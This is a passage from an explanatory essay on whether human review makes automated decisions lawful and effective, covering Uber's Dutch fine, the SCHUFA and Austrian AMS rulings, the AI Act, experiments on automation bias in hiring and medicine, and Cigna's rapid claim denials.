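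Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. It deactivated accounts when it flagged possible fraud or a rating was too low. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority condemned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of these decisions, and found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that, according to the authority, Uber has since stopped the conduct.

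Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, and told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe whom it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which matter to drivers who depend on each week's fares. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

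Since the authority found that nobody had taken part in the decisions, it did not have to decide how much participation would have been enough. It would have faced that harder question, which the Amsterdam court answered, if an Uber employee had confirmed every suspension with one click. The amount of the fine is also not certain to stand. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

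### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied Article 22 without examining the human reviewer. The case is better known as *SCHUFA*, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

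The regional data protection authority rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU took the conditions of Article 22 in turn. The processing was clearly automated, because software alone produced the score. The Court noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. The score also affected OQ significantly, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, as the Wiesbaden court had found. The CJEU concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

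The Court was worried that customers could be left without an explanation of their score. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank might have that duty but could not fulfil it, because it generally does not know how the score was produced. Because the Court treated the score as the decision, SCHUFA's obligations do not depend on whether a bank employee signs off.

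The CJEU also confirmed the usual reading of Article 22 as a ban, but it did not outlaw credit scoring. SCHUFA could still rely on an exception, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law provided a valid one.

How far the ruling reaches depends on the word "strongly". As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU took its description of the banks' behaviour from the referring court. The CJEU set no percentage, so a future claimant has to prove how closely lenders follow a particular score, usually without access to their files. The pattern of outcomes is also an imperfect guide, because conscientious loan officers will agree with a very accurate score nearly every time, and their record will look much like that of officers who never read the file.

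Regulators have begun to apply the ruling. In 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had unlawfully scored a man who wanted an electricity contract, according to *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025) by noyb, the privacy campaign group that represented him. The authority forbade KSV1870 to run such checks on him again without his consent, though its decision was not final. The electricity supplier had also automated its refusal, which made this case easier than one in which a lender's employee had approved the result.

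### Austria's employment algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, presented a harder case. In late 2018 it began piloting a statistical model called AMAS, which estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The inputs included age, gender, education, health, care responsibilities and employment history, and the model deducted points for being a woman. It sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. According to PPC Land, the middle group received intensive support, while the lowest could use most measures but not the expensive specialised training. Advisers had the final say on the grouping.

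The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, effective January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020, ruling that Article 22 does not apply when an adviser makes the decision. The authority appealed, and Austria's highest administrative court waited for the CJEU's judgment in SCHUFA and ruled two weeks later.

In the resulting judgment, *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected the lower court's reasoning. The adviser's formal power to decide did not settle whether the decision was automated, because the bank in SCHUFA had also had the final say. Training and instructions did not settle it either, because even if they showed that the grouping did not rest exclusively on the model, the model could still be decisive. The judges sent the case back because the lower court had not established what other factors advisers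 considered and how much these counted. The judges said they could not yet fully assess whether the model was decisive, although Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco treat the ruling as having classified AMAS as an automated decision.

The Austrian judges' approach matters to anyone in the cleaner's position. In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another used it, and the CJEU stressed that three parties were involved. The Austrian judges applied the same reasoning within a single public body. If they are right, a city that scores claimants with its own software does not avoid Article 22 just because the caseworker works in another office.

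On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service again, this time after looking at how the system was meant to work. PPC Land reports the evidence that persuaded the court. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects. They could see an explanation of the model's result and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. Their training covered matters that the model ignored, such as motivation, debt and housing problems. They were entitled and even obliged to depart from the model's result in individual cases, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices could monitor how often advisers changed the results, and step in if someone routinely accepted them. The court concluded that the advisers' part was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

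The authority had warned that people tend to adopt what an algorithm recommends. The court saw no indication that advisers would do so despite the instructions and controls. That finding is the weakest part of the ruling as reported. The service had postponed mandatory use and then suspended the system, so the court had no period of ordinary operation to examine. The pilot could have shown how often advisers departed from the model, but the reported findings concern rules, training and controls. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database.

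### What would prove a real review

These courts looked for different things. The CJEU considered how often a bad score led to a refusal. The Amsterdam court asked what Uber's employees had done in the drivers' own cases. Austria's highest administrative court asked what besides the model influenced the result. The Federal Administrative Court relied mainly on the employment service's procedures and found no sign that advisers would ignore them.

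The choice of approach could decide the cleaner's case. If her city has an excellent manual telling caseworkers to compare the records with the payslips, it would have a good chance of showing real human involvement under the Federal Administrative Court's approach. Under the SCHUFA approach, however, the score itself would be the decision if refusal follows almost every time a score passes the threshold. If she could obtain the log for her own file, and it showed forty seconds of attention, her case would look much like what happened in Kraków.

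The outcome can also depend on who has the burden of proof. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not convincingly describe a real review, while the Austrian authority lost because there were no signs that reviews would not be genuine. The Amsterdam approach is fairer, since the organisation holds the records and the individual has none. Still, records of the time reviewers spent or the overrides they made are only indirect evidence. The most useful evidence would show how reviewers respond when the software is wrong, but no court seems to have required it.

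Both the Amsterdam and the Austrian judges considered whether the reviewer had heard the person. This is sensible, because a jobseeker can mention a debt problem and a driver can explain a detour, which gives the reviewer information the software did not have. A caseworker who sees only the score and the merged records has little basis for disagreeing with the score.

### Decisions that really do involve a human

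Suppose the cleaner's caseworker in Leeds passes every test. The caseworker reads the file, has the authority to approve the claim, and weighs the score against the other information before refusing the claim. The British safeguards in Article 22C then do not apply, even if the software heavily influenced the decision. But a careful caseworker could still have trusted a score based on double-counted wages.

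Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty should fill this gap in British public law. Lord Diplock described it in a 1976 case as a duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The case concerned grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective schools, which meant choosing pupils within a few months. The education secretary doubted this was possible, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out an earlier scheme to abolish selection. The House of Lords ruled against the minister, who knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

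Huq would apply the same duty to officials who rely on AI. A public body should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the individual case, and the more it relies on the system, the further it should inquire. This argument is attractive because it matters less whether the human review was a token gesture. The cleaner could argue that the council never found out how often the software counts wages twice, without having to show that her caseworker simply approved its recommendation.

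The difficulty is that courts enforce the duty lightly. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that the authority should primarily decide what inquiries to make. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review when the decision affects fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision.

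Craig's doubt seems well founded in a case like the cleaner's. The council could produce the supplier's overall accuracy figure, and a judge might well accept that as enough, even if the software does badly with irregular shifts. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it would not help someone rejected for a job at a private company. Courts enforce it through judicial review, so somebody has to learn about the software and bring a case.

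### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will cover even systems that only advise, so having a person sign off on a decision will not remove those duties. But under Article 6(3), a stand-alone system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions.

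The article names four kinds of task that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, for example in a teacher's grading, as long as the system does not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review;
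- a task that merely prepares for an assessment, such as translating or indexing documents.

SCHUFA more or less called its own work "preparatory". Under the AI Act, that argument fails for any system on the list that profiles people, because such a system is always high-risk. Software that estimates whether the cleaner earns too much profiles her, because it evaluates her economic situation. Her city's supplier therefore could not use the exemption for the scoring system, no matter how clearly its contract states that the caseworker decides.

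The result is less clear if the supplier splits its product, for example into one program that only links payroll and tax records and another that calculates the score. The Act's preamble gives linking data to other sources as an example of preparatory work, but the duplicated month enters the file at this step. A tool that summarises claims for caseworkers raises a similar problem. It may not score anyone, but a summary that leaves out the payslips could determine the outcome. The linking program and the summary tool ought to fail the condition that a system must not materially influence the decision.

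The provider makes that judgement first, before anyone uses the system. It must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The CJEU could look at what banks actually did with SCHUFA's score, but a provider has to predict how busy caseworkers will use a summary, and it saves money by predicting that they will check the original documents.

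### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would keep the word "solely" but make openly automated decisions easier to justify, mainly by widening the contract exception. PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under such a text, presumably because Uber could have argued that automatic deactivation was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

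The change has some merit. A company that can lawfully automate its decisions has less need to pay someone to sign off on them, and its customers would keep the right to human intervention, which they lose when a sham review succeeds in taking a decision outside the rules. But they would get that intervention only after the decision, and only if they asked for it. For drivers whose income stops at once, this is worse than a review beforehand. The change would have little effect on benefit claimants, because a city does not decide on housing benefit under a contract.

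The proposal is also far from certain to become law in this form, since the member states seem less keen on it and the Parliament has yet to settle its position. In its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) predicted at least two to three years of negotiations from December 2025. On that estimate, the present Article 22 will remain in force until at least the end of 2027.

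## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Suppose the cleaner's caseworker wants to check her file, has time to read it, and has the authority to approve the claim. The first thing on the screen is still a recommendation to refuse, and people judge a file differently once they have seen a recommendation.

### How a recommendation changes a judgement

Reviewers accept wrong recommendations partly because of anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever figure is at hand and adjusting too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. A caseworker has more reason to stay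 close to a benefits score, because the score carries some information and the wheel carried none.

The recommendation also changes what the caseworker looks for. Without it, the caseworker would have to add up the cleaner's income and would probably notice that the same month appears twice. When the system has already recommended a refusal, the caseworker instead checks whether anything is obviously wrong with it, and can stop looking once the payroll total turns out to be above the limit. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) report in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists explain automation bias mainly as misplaced attention. The suspected causes include tiredness, a badly designed screen, heavy workloads and a lack of accountability for the outcome.

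The result can be what Green calls an error of commission, where the reviewer follows a bad recommendation, or an error of omission, where the reviewer misses a problem that the software also missed. The experiments below mostly measure errors of commission, because researchers can easily show people a bad recommendation and count how many follow it. They reveal much less about errors of omission.

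### Monitoring a system that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. She pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators who no longer do the work also lose the skills they would need to take over. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, as a refusal based on duplicated wages would.

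Deference is tempting because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation can make fewer mistakes than one who checks them. Suppose the benefits software gets 95 of every 100 claims right. A caseworker who accepts all its recommendations makes five mistakes. A colleague who checks them carefully catches three of those five errors but also overturns five correct recommendations, and so makes seven mistakes. A manager who compares their results will prefer the first caseworker, even though that caseworker did nothing to help the five people whose claims the software got wrong.

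Expertise gives reviewers only limited protection against accepting wrong recommendations. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

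| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares results for correct and incorrect suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped, rather than because incorrect ones did harm. The radiologists had also received ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to trust the system. But people who use useful software will have the same reason to trust it, usually over many more than ten cases.

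### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether a human overseer stops a system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In a second task, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender.

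The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy on the researchers' own measure from 92% to about 85%. The experiment therefore involved a conflict between accuracy and equal treatment.

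In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended partly on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told the group advised by the generic model that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

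The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory systems equally often, but they did not follow either very often. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most of them would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation.

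The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also pushed choices against Italians, while the fair one did not remove the professionals' own national bias. Even a weak influence can change who is chosen overall if it always pushes in the same direction. The professionals' biases partly offset each other, because Germans and Italians each preferred candidates of their own nationality, but the generic system favoured men whoever was using it.

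The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab wrote in *Fair decision-making* (2024) that overseers in the experiment "largely ignored AI advice". In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), it stressed that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its designers had made it fair. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second could easily suggest that the professionals usually followed the system. In the scientific paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (a tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person) rather than automation bias.

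The experiment is poor evidence that reviewers accept every recommendation, because the professionals often overrode the systems. It is much better evidence that scepticism alone does not prevent discrimination, since they were no more inclined to override the discriminatory system and so their overrides did not cancel out its bias.

These results may not generalise far, because the stakes were only a few euros and the job was simply adding up numbers. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers doubted that software could rate an interview at all, which may partly explain why so many ignored its grades. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, and clearer guidance on when to override. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025),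 lists as a main finding that overseers often go along with a system's bias when it fits the organisation's norms. This is plausible, but the evidence seems to come largely from those 13 people.

### Biased advice about equal candidates

Recommendations had far more influence in an American experiment on hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online, most of them not hiring professionals. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two white and two from another racial group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version). The fifth was unqualified and was there to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from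 the other, so the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the simulated system recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only candidates of other races. In a more realistic condition, the researchers gave the system the racial preferences they had measured in three language models. The system favoured white candidates for these jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

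In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson concludes that people were willing to accept the AI system's bias unless it was obvious. But participants may have largely accepted even obvious bias. When the system recommended candidates of only one race, their choices were only 9 to 15 percentage points less extreme than its advice.

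Still, almost none of the individual choices in this experiment were mistakes. The candidates were about equally good, so a participant who let the recommendation break the tie served the employer well. The discrimination was in the pattern of choices, and each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, one of them neutral. A reviewer who checks whether each decision is defensible could approve every one and still pass on all of the system's bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by members of the research team, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not address this influence. The experiment supports that argument for case-by-case review, but it did not test a supervisor who sees the totals.

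Participants' opinions of the advice also did not reliably predict whether it influenced them. Even those who called it poor were much less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the system recommended only non-white ones. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it gives courts reason to doubt a caseworker's statement that the score made no difference, even when the statement is sincere.

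The Italian and German professionals probably resisted advice that the Americans followed largely because their choices were less close. The European applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had their own reasons to prefer one of them. The American CVs differed little, and participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and Huang, who found less over-reliance on easy tasks. If this explanation is right, recommendations matter most in borderline cases such as the cleaner's, where one extra month of wages put her over the limit.

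### Agreeing with advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may accept a recommendation because it confirms what they already believed about people like the claimant, rather than out of deference to the software. Researchers call this selective adherence. It differs from automation bias because the same reviewer will readily reject advice that contradicts those beliefs.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used three Dutch experiments to test for automation bias and for a tendency to follow advice that matches stereotypes. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed an algorithm had made it, and others believed a human expert had. In the first two experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation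 bias. In the second, however, people followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

Only the third experiment used civil servants, 1,345 of them. It again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying partly on an algorithm had wrongly treated many families as fraudsters. They suggest that the scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, but one experiment cannot show whether such alertness lasts.

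The finding on automation bias also shows only that people did not trust an algorithm more than they trusted a human expert. They could still have trusted both too much, and the cleaner would be no better off if her caseworker would have believed a wrong colleague just as readily.

Other evidence on selective adherence is mixed. In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition. In the American hiring experiment, by contrast, people followed advice that contradicted racial stereotypes about as closely as advice that matched them. Their stated beliefs about race and status and their scores on a test of unconscious associations did little to predict their choices.

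The Joint Research Centre's data suggest that professionals did not give extra weight to advice that matched their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched theirs, but agreement would be higher in such cases anyway, because the person was already leaning that way. The professionals' personal preferences had about the same influence on their choices with the fair system, with the generic system and with no system at all. This also eased the researchers' initial worry that prejudiced people might use an unbiased score as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

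When selective adherence occurs, it makes the override rate misleading. A caseworker might check the payslips whenever a refused applicant seems respectable, but accept the refusal when the applicant is a cleaner with a foreign name. The office's records would show enough overrides to make the caseworker seem independent, and would conceal discrimination that the software had not caused. Telling the caseworker to trust the software less would not help the cleaner much, because the caseworker already chooses when to distrust it.

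### Whether explanations help

Experiments give limited support to the idea that reviewers might notice a bad recommendation if they knew the system's reasons for it. The idea seems sensible, and it is one reason the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output.

In the Joint Research Centre's study, the screen clearly showed professionals how the system graded each characteristic, including gender. A man could have two plus signs next to "Male" while the woman beside him had two minus signs next to "Female". Professionals who saw these grades followed the system's advice as often as those whose system ignored gender.

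Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the result. For example, the system would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better. Participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 times alone, then 20 times with a supposed AI assistant, and then 20 times alone again. When a pair included a man and a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others. Half of the groups also saw counterfactual explanations.

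Participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time when the candidates had comparable qualifications, and explanations made no significant difference. Only eight of the 294 people in the analysis reported any systematic bias, although each of them had seen 14 mixed pairs in which the assistant always favoured the same gender. The question was open-ended and optional, so a few more may have noticed the bias without reporting it. But 51 people tried to work out the assistant's method, and suggested theories such as a preference for education or for whoever appeared on the left.

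The explanations could hardly have helped them, because the stated reasons were false. In mixed pairs, gender alone determined the recommendation. The researchers' program then gave as the reason a quality on which the rejected candidate had scored lower, such as education, although a higher score would not have changed the outcome. Real systems can produce the same problem unintentionally, since an explanation can mention a true weakness in a file but omit what decided the case. For example, a caseworker who reads that the cleaner would have qualified with a lower income does not find out about the duplicated month.

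The explanations seemed to affect participants' later decisions. When participants went back to deciding alone, those who had seen no explanations leaned towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. Kuhl and Bush suspect that this was a form of resistance, which may have replaced one bias with another. The study had only 130 participants across four groups, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs an oversight procedure around it.

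An explanation can also make bad advice more harmful. In *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for descriptions of patients with depression, some presented without advice and others with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers measured accuracy against a consensus of experts. Recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and wrong recommendations with a brief, easily understood explanation made clinicians significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

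Some evidence suggests that explanations can help reviewers. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance by 21% compared with scores for the importance of each factor. Wilson and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and others, who found explanations more valuable when the task was difficult. But the cleaner's caseworker would probably gain more from seeing the payroll entries next to the payslips, where the repeated month is visible, than from an explanation of how the model weighed the cleaner's income.

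### What "remain aware" can achieve

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias only briefly, requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no other EU legislation that explicitly names a cognitive bias, and they found little in the drafting history to explain why the Act names only this one. The Act does not mention the tendency to accept advice that fits a stereotype. It also omits algorithm aversion, although the Joint Research Centre found more of it than of automation bias.

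Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely telling people that automation bias exists. The Joint Research Centre experiment suggests that such a notice might do little. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but those users relied on it as much as others relied on the fair one. Although the warning concerned the system's bias rather than users' tendency to trust it, it was more specific than a general notice about automation bias would be.

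A more active reminder may do better. Before choosing candidates, some participants in the American hiring experiment took the test of unconscious associations, which resembles those used in workplace bias training. Their choices followed racial stereotypes less, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons. The overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was, so the remedy is worth studying further but remains unproven.

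Warnings can also make reviewers too distrustful. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider who wants to be safe under Article 14 has an incentive to encourage reviewers to doubt the software, for instance by adding a note of uncertainty to every result. Reviewers might then overturn correct decisions, and a wrongly overturned approval would hurt a claimant as much as a wrong refusal. The Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as machines do not take over the decision, and that choice would harm some claimants.

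The duty also falls on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that the "training" and "support" Article 26 requires of deployers include making overseers aware of automation bias. This is a reasonable interpretation, but a city could dispute it because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

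Enforcement is even harder because awareness is a state of mind. A provider could argue that it only has to *enable* awareness and isn't responsible for a reviewer who ignores a clear warning. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which would mean little if nobody checked whether the measures worked. On their view, evidence of automation bias could count as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty, and a breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine.

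Somebody would then have to prove that the bias occurred. The cleaner has only one wrong refusal and the caseworker who approved it. The caseworker may have trusted the score too much, but may also have misread a payslip, disliked the cleaner or been in a hurry. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider too expensive and slow to re-create for a lawsuit. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the caseworkers had been told about the bias and check the time stamps for suspiciously short intervals.

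Proving bias requires some idea of what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider treats a hiring system as unfair if women's selection rate is less than 80% of men's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. Women's rate is 75% of men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but a reviewer could reasonably think that a difference of one person proves nothing. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

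Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that a decision can still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met all their duties under the AI Act and the reviewer is fully aware of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the technical standards for the AI Act should require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with current research on how people interact with AI, covering all relevant biases and not only automation bias. This would improve on a fixed warning, but the research is so divided that a provider could find support for almost any design. A company could cite the Joint Research Centre as evidence that professionals already distrust AI, and its critics could cite the American hiring experiment as evidence of the opposite. Laux and Ruschemeier also mention a possible "gold standard", testing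 each oversight arrangement for automation bias with the people and software involved, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

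## Reviewers without time, information or authority

A caseworker who understands automation bias and resists it can still fail to correct the error in the cleaner's case. Forty seconds per file is too little time to add up several months of wages. If the screen shows only the payroll total, the caseworker can't see that one month appears twice. And a caseworker who gets into trouble for departing from recommendations may notice the mistake and let it stand. The office controls all of these conditions, so it can decide in advance how much oversight takes place.

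### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, the American insurer that managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test not "medically necessary". The denial letter was signed by a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that the same doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

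Under a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", Cigna listed tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which it would pay for them. If the codes on a bill match the list, software approves the claim; otherwise it goes to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that fifty took ten seconds. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours among all of them.

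Cigna publicly rejects this account, describing PxDx as a simple sorting tool for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. It also says patients have already been treated by then, and doctors in its network should not bill them for the treatment. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that, according to the company, a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. The former doctor also mentioned batches of 50, so the two sides seem to agree on how the claims arrive but disagree about what the doctor does with them.

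The 94% figure is no defence against the main complaint, because few people object to software that pays a bill. Many American states require a doctor's review before an insurer *refuses* a claim on medical grounds. Whether a particular patient needed a test depends on the medical record, and the codes contain only what the treating doctor wrote on the bill. A reviewer could therefore spot an obvious mismatch between two codes in a second, as Cigna could argue, without learning whether the test was needed. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor then read his record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it. One case is not enough to tell how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and most may well have been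 correct under Cigna's coverage policies.

The reviews were probably short for financial reasons. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, in which a nurse and then a medical director look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheap tests, it had therefore been less expensive to pay the claim. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and its officials estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost. Cigna says that its clients receive the savings and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but the denials only made financial sense if the doctors spent almost no time on them.

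### What a court made of the button

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" was contrary to the plan's plain language. California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge observed that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

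The judge treated a lack of time as a reason to doubt that any oversight took place, and a European court could reason in the same way about the "support" that the AI Act requires for overseers. But at this stage of an American lawsuit, a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Whether PxDx is called an algorithm matters little for oversight, since a fixed list of codes can refuse a claim as effectively as a machine learning model.

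The patients also had trouble proving that the system had processed their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had no such letter. The three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge ended their legal claims about the process. By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October as the date for their request to represent a wider class of patients, and an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet ruled on whether the 1.2-second figure is correct.

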